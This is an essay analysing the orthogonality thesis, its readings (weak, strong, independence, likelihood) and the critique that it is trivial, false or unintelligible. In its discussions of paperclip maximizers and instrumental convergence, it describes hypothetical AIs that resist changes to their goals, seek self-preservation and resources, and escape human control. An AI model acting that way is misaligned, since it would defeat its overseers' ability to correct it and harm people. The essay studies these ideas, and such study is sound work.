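# Is the orthogonality thesis trivial, false or unintelligible?

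## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and in how many versions?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could be extremely intelligent and still want more or less anything, such as to cure diseases, count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi forever. An "agent" here is anything that pursues goals, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in 2012, and it has come up regularly in debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since.

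In those debates, the thesis is mostly used to argue that nobody can count on a machine to behave well just because it is intelligent. Many people suspect that a machine much cleverer than any human would work out what is right, or would at least notice that some goals are stupid, and would behave accordingly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, list the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The other premise is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Critics reply that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. The reading matters because at least four different claims go by the name.

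### Bostrom's formulation

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal" whether it is dim, brilliant or somewhere in between. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point would stand for a possible agent. Müller and Cannon illustrate the idea with chess computers, which differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. They also doubt that either goals or intelligence can be ordered along a single dimension, so the graph is best taken as a metaphor.

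A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else, as when someone takes a dull job for the wages. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom pairs it with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would still tend to seek many of the same means: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources. So the orthogonality thesis allows that agents with different final goals may behave alike in many ways, and that their behaviour may be predictable. An observer might predict what a superintelligence will do from what its designers intended, if they were competent, from which human brain they copied, or from which means would serve almost any end.

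Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is called instrumental intelligence below. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan superbly around his preference, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

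He handles morality in the same way. Suppose that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understands them must be motivated to act on them (a strong version of moral internalism). Bostrom argues that the thesis could still be true if an agent could have flawless instrumental intelligence while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand morality fully. He defines intelligence this narrowly because he wants to know what various systems would do, and a system that fails every test of wisdom or decency may still be very powerful.

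Then there are the caveats. The phrase "more or less" makes room for a few exceptions:

- A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory.
- For an agent to really have a goal, the goal may need to be wired into how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
- An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

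Müller and Cannon read the hedge as covering paradoxes like the last of these, not any ethical limit on goals. In 2012 Bostrom called such constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post comparing the paper with his book *Superintelligence*, notes that the book drops the adjective but leaves the thesis unchanged.

Bostrom explains in the paper's fourth footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, which is the most important caveat for what follows. The thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

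### The paperclip maximizer

The stock example of such an agent is older than the thesis. In his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later in the essay, he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a bad mistake in designing a machine's goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this because planets are raw material for its goal, not because it bears a grudge or reasons badly.

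According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the paperclip maximizer was an appealing example because people are unlikely to build one and because paperclips carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry's new title reflects a disagreement about what the example was meant to show. Many readers took it as a warning about careless instructions, where people ask a machine for paperclips and it makes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom the entry credits with the first mention of the idea, has since said that he meant a different failure, in which people give the machine a sensible goal but the machine internally develops a different one that looks arbitrary to them. The distinction doesn't matter for the orthogonality thesis, which concerns whether a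 brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, however it might come about.

### The weak form and the strong form

Yudkowsky states the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a now-defunct website of explanations. He uses an example involving aliens to distinguish a weak form of the thesis from a strong one.

Suppose that aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people made. People would have no special trouble asking how many paperclips a plan would produce and looking for plans that produce a great many. They would keep growing food, and they would do scientific research when it led to more paperclips. So making paperclips is a tractable problem, even for minds that don't care about paperclips for their own sake.

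In the weak form, since the problem is tractable, there is some possible agent that works on it unpaid because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that the only difficulty in its thinking is working out which plans lead to lots of paperclips. Arbital also states this as a comparison, in which an agent that simply wants paperclips could do the job at least as well as anyone could do it for the aliens' money.

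Suppose that a mind devoted to paperclips had to stop itself from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this blind spot made it worse at thinking in general. The weak form might still be true, since a fairly intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. The strong form would be false, because a mind making paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and could become far more intelligent.

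Some goals fail the aliens' test from the start. Nobody could collect a reward for making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or for making a certain scrambled code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, come out as zero as often as possible. An agent with such a goal would be stuck too, but this doesn't contradict the strong form, which claims only that agents are as tractable as their goals. Yudkowsky uses "tractable" to cover only the outward problem of finding actions that achieve the goal. If agents turned out to have special trouble holding on to certain goals, or building successors that share them, he would count that as evidence against the thesis, because he wants it to be true in fact and not by definition. He sets aside goals that dictate how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

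Both forms begin with "there exists at least one possible agent", so neither is a claim about every kind of agent. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a very powerful learning machine, can only care about what comes in through its senses, such as a reward signal. Reworking it to care about real diamonds in the world would be hard, but Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about AIXI-tl that doesn't count against the thesis. The thesis does contradict a family of views he calls inevitabilist, such as the view that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, or that a paperclip maximizer would think its goal over, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

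The strong form has stricter and looser versions, depending on how efficient the paperclip maximizer must be for the thesis to count as true. In the comments under the article, Yudkowsky suggests that it would be enough for the maximizer to have roughly equal technology and 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap in efficiency shrinks towards nothing as systems become more sophisticated.

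The newest restatement, *Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the strong form in everyday terms. One person learns carpentry because she needs a table and her neighbour learns it because he enjoys it, and his enjoyment doesn't make the carpentry any harder. Their main example is a mind that could work out how to produce huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. For every such mind, they argue, there could be another whose actions are driven directly by the same calculations. That second mind might calculate which acts are morally best more accurately than any human, and might get full marks in a written ethics exam, but the results wouldn't motivate it. Yudkowsky and Soares add, much as Bostrom does in his footnote, that none of this bears on how easy it is to create an AI with a particular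 goal, and that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

### The independence reading and the likelihood reading

Every version so far has been about what could exist, but the words "orthogonal" and "independent" suggest something else to many people. The thesis's defenders use "independent" freely. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a long defence of the thesis, opens by describing it as the idea that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other". Only later does it narrow the target to the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, states the two ideas in consecutive sentences, as if they were the same.

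Two traits can occur in almost any combination without being independent. Almost any adult height can go with almost any weight, within limits, but the two are not statistically independent, because knowing that a stranger is very tall helps you guess their weight. The independence reading of the orthogonality thesis is the claim that knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help you guess its goals at all.

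*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to separate these readings and find out how common the independence reading is. In one small poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone then objected that "no relationship" could just mean that neither strictly implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, although an early comment calling the statistical answer clearly false may have put people off it. The author guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be about independence.

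The same post describes a further claim that people attach to the name, about the AI systems that people will actually build. In its milder version, there is a substantial chance that those systems will be unfriendly to humans. In the version used here, the likelihood reading, they will probably have goals that people do not want. Whether they will depends on who builds them and how, as Armstrong himself points out. He writes that a specific team will build the first such AIs by specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals, and that the thesis is useful to that team mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's paper does compare how hard different goals would be to build in. It says early on that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. It concludes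 that a superintelligence devoted to the digits of pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare, and "probably technically easier" to build.

### The four versions side by side

Some notation makes these versions easier to tell apart. The letters *a* and *b* stand for agents, *g* for a final goal and *k* for a level of intelligence. I(*a*) is how intelligent *a* is, G(*a*) is its final goal, and S(*a*, *g*) is how good *a* is at achieving *g*. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and P means "the probability that". In the weak and strong forms, "∀*g*" means "for almost every goal", to allow for the exceptions above.

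| Version | In words | In notation | Where the weight falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak form | For almost any goal, and any level of intelligence, some possible agent has that goal and is at least that intelligent. | ∀*g* ∀*k* ∃*a*: G(*a*) = *g* and I(*a*) ≥ *k* | "there exists" |
| Strong form | Take almost any goal, and any agent *b* that would pursue it for pay. Some possible agent wants it for its own sake and is at least as good at achieving it. | ∀*g* ∀*b* ∃*a*: G(*a*) = *g* and S(*a*, *g*) ≥ S(*b*, *g*) | "there exists", measured against every hired agent |
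| Independence reading | For every goal and every level of intelligence, learning the level leaves the probability of the goal unchanged. | ∀*g* ∀*k*: P(G(*a*) = *g*, given I(*a*) = *k*) = P(G(*a*) = *g*) | "for every", applied to probabilities |
| Likelihood reading | An advanced AI that people actually build will probably have goals that people do not want. | P(G(*a*) is unwanted, given that people build *a*) > ½ | "probably" |

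In the weak form, "for every goal" comes before "there exists an agent", so different goals may call for different agents. Reversing the order would mean that a single agent can take on any goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the two as orthogonality "in design", where engineers could construct a system for any goal, and orthogonality "at runtime", where one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The weak form requires only orthogonality in design.

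The range of agents also changes halfway down the table. In the first two rows, *a* may be any possible agent, including ones that nobody will ever build. A probability has to be defined over some population, so in the third row *a* comes from a collection of agents, and anyone who asserts independence has to specify which collection. In the last row, the collection is the advanced AIs that people make.

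The strong form more or less implies the weak one, because if highly intelligent agents could make paperclips for pay, equally capable agents could make them for their own sake. Neither form implies anything about probabilities. In a world where every combination of mind and goal is possible, but where people only ever build benevolent machines, both forms are true and the likelihood reading is false. The likelihood reading might well be true even if independence is false, for example if high intelligence reliably made agents want power, since intelligence would then be a good clue to their goals. Getting from independence to likelihood requires an extra premise about how rare acceptable goals are. The usual premise, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports it, is that goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence picked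 at random would almost certainly not have one.

### The main arguments for the thesis

One argument starts from the huge number of possible minds. Bostrom points out that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, had nearly identical brains, and that all human minds form a small cluster in a much larger space. Yudkowsky argues that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and the statement "no mind has this property" has that many chances to be false. The argument applies to any property of minds, including their goals.

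Another argument for the thesis goes back to David Hume, who observed that statements about what is do not by themselves imply statements about what ought to be. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a purely factual question, so an agent can be excellent at answering it without any view about what it ought to do. Hume also held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom thinks this view supports the thesis, but he does not think the thesis depends on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them.

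According to the argument from stability, an agent that can rewrite itself has reason to keep its current goals, because it judges any change by those goals. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and foresees that more would if he took it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to be made benevolent, because fewer paperclips would result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a friendly superintelligence would have the same reason to stay friendly. He later listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

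Finally, some formal models of agents let the designer choose any goal. In the classical model, an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. If the designer replaces the function, the same kind of agent pursues a different goal. AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, works this way with any reward signal. AIXI cannot rewrite itself, but Yudkowsky cites later work on agents that reason about their own successors and keep their goals stable, and the designer can choose any utility function for those agents too. As of early 2017, they needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Armstrong adds that humans and neural networks have no separate component for the goal. For agents like these he uses other arguments, starting with the enormous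 range of things that humans have already wanted.

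## Who says the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, and what must such a charge show?

Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher, charges that moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes the same charge against the orthogonality thesis. Bush has explained at more length what he means by each of the three words, so his version is easier to start with.

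### Bush's case against moral realism

In Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023), a podcast interview, Bush defines a moral realist as someone who believes in "stance-independent" moral facts, which are not made true by anyone's values, preferences or standards. If murder is wrong in this sense, it is wrong whatever any person or culture believes, or whatever is written in any holy book. Naturalist realists identify moral facts with facts that science could study, such as what increases happiness and decreases suffering. Non-naturalist realists deny that moral facts reduce to facts of this kind. Bush admits that it is easier to describe what non-naturalists reject than what they believe, but he compares their moral facts to the fact that two plus two equals four, which nobody finds in nature.

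Bush argues that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. He mostly calls naturalism trivial. If a naturalist says that moral facts are facts about what increases or decreases wellbeing, Bush replies that he already believed in facts about wellbeing and asks what difference it makes to call them moral. Someone could similarly define "God" as a particular chair and conclude that God exists, which would be true under that definition but would teach nobody anything about God. Bush doesn't think naturalists deliberately do anything this crude, but he thinks relabelling facts as moral would achieve no more. Other naturalists claim to have discovered what moral facts are rather than defined them, and Bush rejects some of their accounts because they fit the evidence badly. He reserves "unintelligible" for non-naturalists who appeal to reasons that bind people whatever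 they care about. He says such notions may not make sense and their defenders have failed to explain them.

One critic objected that "red things are red" is boring but also true. A naturalist theory that is trivially true is still true, which is awkward for Bush, who is more than 99% confident that moral realism is wrong. Bush conceded that a trivial theory need not be false and said he wouldn't insist that naturalism is false. He objected instead that naturalists miss the point, because he wants to know whether morality has authority over people regardless of their aims. The critic added that some philosophers think much of mathematics is true purely because of what its terms mean, yet hardly anyone thinks it is not worth bothering with. Bush replied that mathematics is useful and that naturalist moral facts, as far as he can tell, are not. So by "trivial" he means something like "makes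 no practical difference", which is different from being true by definition.

### Belrose's charge against the orthogonality thesis

Belrose was answering a Twitter post in which Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that can "calculate which actions" would fill a galaxy with paperclips. Yudkowsky claimed that people could "just as easily have" one that fills it. This is the strong form without the aliens. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an introductory entry on the subject, quotes a shorter slogan for it, "preferences are no harder to embody than to calculate". The dispute was partly about whether Yudkowsky was rewriting history by presenting this as what the thesis had always meant. It seems he was not, since the post closely matches the strong form on Arbital.

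Belrose replied that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one interprets it. She called it false if it is "a claim about the probability of certain (intelligence, goal) pairs occurring". That charge applies to the independence reading, and also to the likelihood reading if that reading is a claim about which pairs people will produce. "Trivial" most naturally applies to the weak form, the claim only that a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal is possible.

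In *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, Belrose (2024) announced a video in which she and Bush discuss the thesis and Bostrom's wider argument in *Superintelligence*. In comments on the video, she wrote that she thinks the thesis is false and that "even if it were true it'd be trivial". She called the strong form "pretty obviously false", partly because training data for some goals is harder to come by. She added that the thesis is trivially true only on "bad, unhelpful definitions" of "intelligence" and "goal".

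That last remark makes sense if by "trivial" she means, as Bush does, that nothing important would follow from the claim. If she meant "obviously true", she would be calling the same claim obviously true and false. She also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim while relying on a bolder one. That accusation fits the first meaning, because she thinks the modest claim is too weak to support any conclusion about danger.

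The charge "unintelligible" is harder to match to one of the four versions. It may best fit the independence reading when nobody says which agents that reading is about. But a speaker can fix this by naming a population, such as all AI systems that companies release in a certain decade, so the claim looks unfinished rather than meaningless. Any other problem would have to lie in the words "intelligence" and "goal", and would then affect all four versions.

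Yudkowsky's sentence about paperclips has a trivial reading and a more interesting one. If "calculate which actions" means that the machine has already worked out every action in full detail, then a second machine only has to carry out the list, and hardly anyone would deny that it could. If it means that the machine could find a good plan if someone paid it to, then being driven by the goal is a further step beyond being able to plan for it, and the strong form of the thesis is about that step. A critic who shows that the sentence is trivial on the first reading has not yet addressed the second.

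### The form of the argument

In the notation of the previous section, with *r* standing for a reading of the thesis, the charge is:

∀*r*: *r* is trivial, or *r* is false, or *r* is unintelligible.

The charge that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible covers every reading of it, so one clear, true and informative reading refutes the charge. To establish it, a critic needs a complete list of readings and a separate argument against each.

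Other arguments with three options can show more easily that their options are exhaustive. In *Debate*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread on whether morality is objective, a defender of moral realism argues that a moral statement can fail to be stance-independently true in only three ways. It might be neither true nor false, it might be false, or it might be true only because of what someone thinks. The defender then says that many moral statements don't seem to fit any of these. Opponents can dispute the examples, but there is no fourth way to fail, because the options come from asking whether the statement is true or false at all, then whether it is true, and then whether its truth depends on anyone's stance.

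The same method can be applied to the charge against orthogonality. For each reading of the thesis, we can ask whether it makes sense, then whether it is true, then whether it is worth knowing. A reading that fails the first test is unintelligible, one that fails the second is false, and one that fails the third is trivial. A reading that passes all three is a good thesis. Bush and Belrose claim that no reading does. They may be right, but the form of the argument gives no reason to think so. Showing it requires examining each reading.

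The previous section distinguished four readings of the thesis, while the title of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives a different count. Other readings fall outside those four. *Orthogonality is expensive* takes the thesis to be that an AI system's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart", which is a claim about how a system is put together. Some people take it to include the claim that an agent could keep any goal fixed while it improves itself. Bostrom moves within two sentences from AIs that one can "easily conceive" of to AIs that "would be easier to create", but being conceivable is not quite the same as being possible. People can imagine someone announcing the largest prime number, although there is no such number. Each reading divides further depending on how one defines "intelligence" and "goal".

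A critic probably can't list every possible reading of the thesis, but it is fair to ask for every reading that people rely on when they argue about AI. If the critic showed that each of these is trivial, false or unintelligible, the thesis would not help the existing arguments, though someone might still come up with a better version.

The charge legitimately requires defenders to choose one reading of the thesis and show that it is clear, true and informative. They can't rely on the weak form for clarity and on the likelihood reading for practical importance.

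### What each charge has to prove

A critic who calls a reading of the thesis trivial could mean that it is true by definition, that it is obvious, or that it makes no difference to the argument at hand. A claim can be trivial in one of these senses but not in another. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, follows from the axioms of mathematics, but it was far from obvious and took more than 350 years to prove.

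Whether something is obvious depends on the audience. One respondent to Belrose agreed that the possibility claim belongs under "trivial" but preferred to call it extremely obvious to them, because some people do deny it. Another pointed out that the thesis had once changed Yudkowsky's mind. Identifying people who really deny the claim takes some care, though. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who holds that anyone who accepts what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis has to stop regarding education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Someone can reject that version and still find the weak form obvious.

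A critic who calls the thesis trivial has to say which argument it adds nothing to, because a claim can matter to one argument and not to another. *What is the orthogonality thesis?* notes that people use the thesis against the idea that AI will converge on human morality however anyone designs it. The weak form contradicts that idea, so it is useful there, but it doesn't help someone estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

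The evidence that would show a reading to be false depends on the reading:

- Against the weak form, a critic must show that some ordinary goal can't belong to any highly intelligent agent at all. Failing to build one wouldn't show this.
- Against the strong form, the critic must find a goal that agents could pursue well for pay but that no agent could pursue as well for its own sake.
- The independence reading is the easiest to refute, because any reliable link between intelligence and goals in the relevant population is enough.
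- The likelihood reading calls for evidence about the systems that people build and how they build them.

Belrose's point about training data can refute one wording of the strong form and leave another untouched. *What is the orthogonality thesis?* describes the strong form as the claim that *creating* AI systems with arbitrary goals involves no special difficulty, and Yudkowsky's phrase "just as easily have" suggests the same reading. If that is the claim, a shortage of training data for some goals counts against it. Arbital's wording is about the *existence* of an agent with the goal, and such an agent might work well even if nobody knew how to train it.

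"Unintelligible" is the most serious of the three charges and the easiest to make too quickly. A vague claim can still be intelligible, because it has clear cases as well as borderline ones. "More or less any final goal" is vague, but it clearly includes making paperclips and excludes making a number both even and odd. A critic who does not understand the thesis may just need a better explanation or more time to study it. To show that a claim is unintelligible, a critic has to make it plausible that nobody could say what would make it true or false. The natural way is to ask defenders to restate the claim, then show that each restatement either makes no sense or is a different claim.

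Cultural relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false relative to a culture, raises a similar problem. It is hard to say which culture counts for someone who has moved abroad, or whether a culture's standards are those of its majority or its authorities. On Clearer Thinking, Bush says that such difficulties don't rule out a principled answer, even a convoluted one. The host, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a theory in physics can be right even if it is very hard to understand or write down. But Bush also says that if it is a complete mystery which group a speaker could have in mind, it would be strange to insist that the speaker means some particular group. The same standard is fair for the orthogonality thesis. The difficulty of defining "intelligence" isn't enough to show that the thesis is unintelligible, but it would be a serious problem if nobody could say, even roughly, what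 makes one agent more intelligent than another.

Nobody can consistently call the same reading both unintelligible and false, because a claim has to mean something before it can be false. Someone can consistently call a reading both false and trivial, as in Belrose's remark, if "trivial" means "unimportant".

### Could one attack natural selection in the same way?

One respondent to Belrose argued that the same charge would work against the theory of natural selection, because "what survives, survives" is trivial if one leaves out mutation. The respondent asked whether biologists are therefore guilty of a motte-and-bailey, retreating to the trivial claim when challenged and bringing mutation back afterwards, and whether that would be a good argument against evolution.

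The reply doesn't spell out all three parts, but they are easy to supply. "What survives, survives" is trivial. "Every feature of every organism exists because it helped its ancestors survive" is false, since some features are accidents or side effects. "The fittest survive" looks empty or obscure if nobody can say what fitness is apart from surviving. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that natural selection is trivial, false or unintelligible.

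This argument fails because its list leaves out the reading that biologists use, which is roughly that if members of a population differ in an inherited trait that affects how many offspring they leave, the trait will tend to become more or less common. Take 1,000 moths, half of them dark and half pale. Birds eat 40% of the dark ones and 60% of the pale ones, leaving 300 dark and 200 pale. If both kinds then breed equally well and the young inherit their parents' colour, 60% of the next generation will be dark. If colour depends instead on what the caterpillars ate, the next generation may be half dark and half pale again. The arithmetic is trivial, but it takes fieldwork to find out whether a real population of moths meets the conditions, and it may not.

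So the parody succeeds against anyone who finds a trivial reading, a false one and a confused one and stops there, because almost any theory has a slogan, an exaggeration and a badly defined term. It doesn't refute Belrose, though. Biologists can defend natural selection by giving a reading that is clear, true and not trivial, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis has to do the same.

The person who made the comparison offered as a candidate the argument that an intelligence can have any goal, but most arbitrarily chosen goals are bad, just as rearranging the atoms in someone's body at random might cure their cancer but would almost certainly kill them. This suggests that nobody should build a superintelligence with random goals and expect it to become good as it gets smarter. The argument can be informative even if the claim about possible goals is trivial. But it also depends heavily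 on the claim that most goals are bad, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply. The thesis also doesn't show that real developers would end up with anything like a random goal.

The strong form is a better candidate for the missing reading, because it claims more than possibility and doesn't need a premise about which goals are common. Belrose thinks it is false. If she is right, her trilemma passes this test, but only because of her evidence against the strong form.

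## Is it trivial to say that any goal is possible for an intelligent agent?

Belrose's word "trivial" fits the weak form of the thesis best. If "trivial" means that nothing important follows from the weak form, whether the complaint is right depends on which argument about AI the weak form is used in. The word could also mean that the weak form is true by definition, or that it is obvious. These two complaints are about the claim itself, and they need separate answers because a claim can be obvious without being true by definition. For example, it is obvious that rich people can be unhappy, but nobody could learn this from a definition of "rich".

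### Does the definition of "intelligence" settle the matter?

Defenders of the thesis usually define intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Armstrong uses "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" interchangeably for an agent that can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". The goal could be to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel sees a limitation in this way of modelling intelligence, but anyone who accepts it can't object that a Mickey Mouse maximizer is too silly to count as intelligent. The thesis may therefore seem to follow from the definition alone.

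Defining "intelligence" without mentioning goals only partly establishes that any goal is possible for an intelligent agent. Two definitions can be independent of each other even though the things they define are not. The perimeter of a triangle is the sum of its sides, and its area is half its base times its height. Neither definition mentions the other, but it can be proved that a triangle with a perimeter of 12 centimetres can't have an area of more than about 6.9 square centimetres, which it reaches when all three sides are equal. Some fact about minds might likewise prevent very capable ones from wanting certain things, and the definition of "intelligence" doesn't rule this out. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, another version of Armstrong's paper, uses the same definition and still treats the question as mainly empirical.

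It would beg the question to count an agent as intelligent only if it would do well at whatever goal it had. Read strictly, this condition assumes that an intelligent agent could have any goal, so the thesis follows if even one such agent is possible. A defender can instead say that an intelligent agent would do well at any task someone paid it to do. That leaves open whether any agent could want the same results for their own sake.

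Some philosophers prefer a "thick" notion of intelligence, on which an agent with unreasonable aims isn't really intelligent. This makes the thesis false by definition, just as the question-begging definition makes it true. On Arbital, Yudkowsky replies that the choice of word doesn't affect what a machine can do. If a paperclip maximizer can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy), it can still build them if we don't call it intelligent. The weak form can therefore be stated without the word, as the claim that something could invent new technologies and build Dyson spheres purely for the sake of paperclips, which isn't true or false by definition.

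### Geraschenko's dilemma

The word "goal" could also make the thesis true by definition. Anton Geraschenko (2016) raised this problem in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital's article, years before Belrose made her charge. He worried that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they want to draw conclusions from it, and that they may switch between the two versions without noticing.

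His argument turns on "goal space", the collection of goals that the thesis is about. If Γ stands for that collection, the weak form becomes:

∀*g* in Γ, ∀*k*, ∃*a*: G(*a*) = *g* and I(*a*) ≥ *k*.

Whether the thesis is trivial depends on what Γ contains. If Γ contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, then it is a tautology that powerful agents can have any goal in Γ. Geraschenko complains that this tautology distracts people from finding out which goals those are. If Γ instead contains every goal that people's current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, the thesis is not trivial, but he thinks it is unlikely to be true, because that understanding is incomplete. An agent that understood things like symmetry might face restrictions on its goals that nobody has thought of yet.

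*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly distinguishes two readings of the modest version of the thesis. It could mean that nobody knows of a proof or physical law that ties motivation closely to intelligence, which is too trivial to need an argument. It could also mean that no such law exists, which needs an argument.

Geraschenko tried the thesis on five statements. Each says that there are arbitrarily powerful agents of a certain kind:

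- agents with circular preferences
- agents that maximize paperclips
- agents that maximize phlogiston
- agents that are not reflective, meaning that they don't reason about themselves
- agents whose values are aligned with humanity's.

An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If it starts with juice and pays a penny for each swap it likes, after three swaps it will have juice again and be three pence poorer. Supporters of the thesis had told Geraschenko that goal space excludes such preferences, and he saw no reason to think that this would be the only exclusion.

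Yudkowsky replied that he found the example odd. He took it to show that the argument from the number of possible minds is crude, since that argument might seem to support the possibility of powerful agents with circular preferences. His later arguments, such as the one from stability, don't support that possibility. He also saw no harm in leaving such agents out of the thesis, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible among agents with consistent preferences, and every argument he knew of that relies on the thesis would still hold.

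Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Geraschenko asked why paperclips should be any different if a powerful agent couldn't have the goal of maximizing phlogiston. A machine that learned that static electricity can attract papers might broaden what it counts as a paperclip. Yudkowsky thought the same answer applies to both goals, and he pointed to a discussion of an AI that considers only theories built on classical atoms.

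The test with the paying aliens partly supports him, since nobody could make phlogiston for pay either. But it is still unclear what the agent would want after learning some chemistry, and Geraschenko was asking the same question about paperclips.

On reflection, Yudkowsky allowed that very powerful unreflective agents may exist as mathematical possibilities, but he doubted that most AIs would be like this in the long run. Geraschenko had already suggested that if the answer is an easy yes, people are defining "mind space" too broadly for it to be useful. He didn't think the thesis was a convincing argument that agents with humanity's values could be arbitrarily powerful, and thought it would be better to argue that humanity itself could develop that much cognitive power.

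### The comparison with prime numbers

Geraschenko explained that he had picked circular preferences only as an example of something that the size of mind space seems to support but that fails for another reason. He compared the argument from size to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because "there are so many integers". Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation. For example, 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 and no other product of primes. The statement "no number has two prime factorisations" has infinitely many chances to be false, far more than Yudkowsky's statement about minds, but a theorem rules them all out. Geraschenko doubted that a theorem showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals was impossible.

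Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from size would prove far too much if people treated it as conclusive. He kept it, along with Hume's point about facts and values, to counteract equally sloppy intuitions, as when people ask what this strange new species called "AI" will want. He relied more on the later arguments, especially the formal models of agents that remain stable with any utility function.

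Geraschenko was still not satisfied. Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill suggests that agents will try to keep their preferences, but it doesn't show that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. He also thought that models with unlimited computing power cover a broader range of minds than anyone needs to care about. He agreed that it is unreasonable to expect every AI to end up with one particular goal, but pointed out that someone can reject that idea without accepting the orthogonality thesis.

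Arbital includes a similar check on the arguments, which is whether they would also show that some highly intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from size would, and so would one version of Hume's argument, which says that something inside a mind causes each of its value judgments, so a mind with different causes could judge differently. Yudkowsky concedes that a sceptic could say these arguments support only an "ultraweak" thesis. The argument from stability works differently for beliefs and goals. An agent that thinks the sky is green, but allows that it might be blue, has a reason to check a sensor and change its mind, but a paperclip maximizer has no reason to let a sensor change what it wants, because it wouldn't expect more paperclips as a result.

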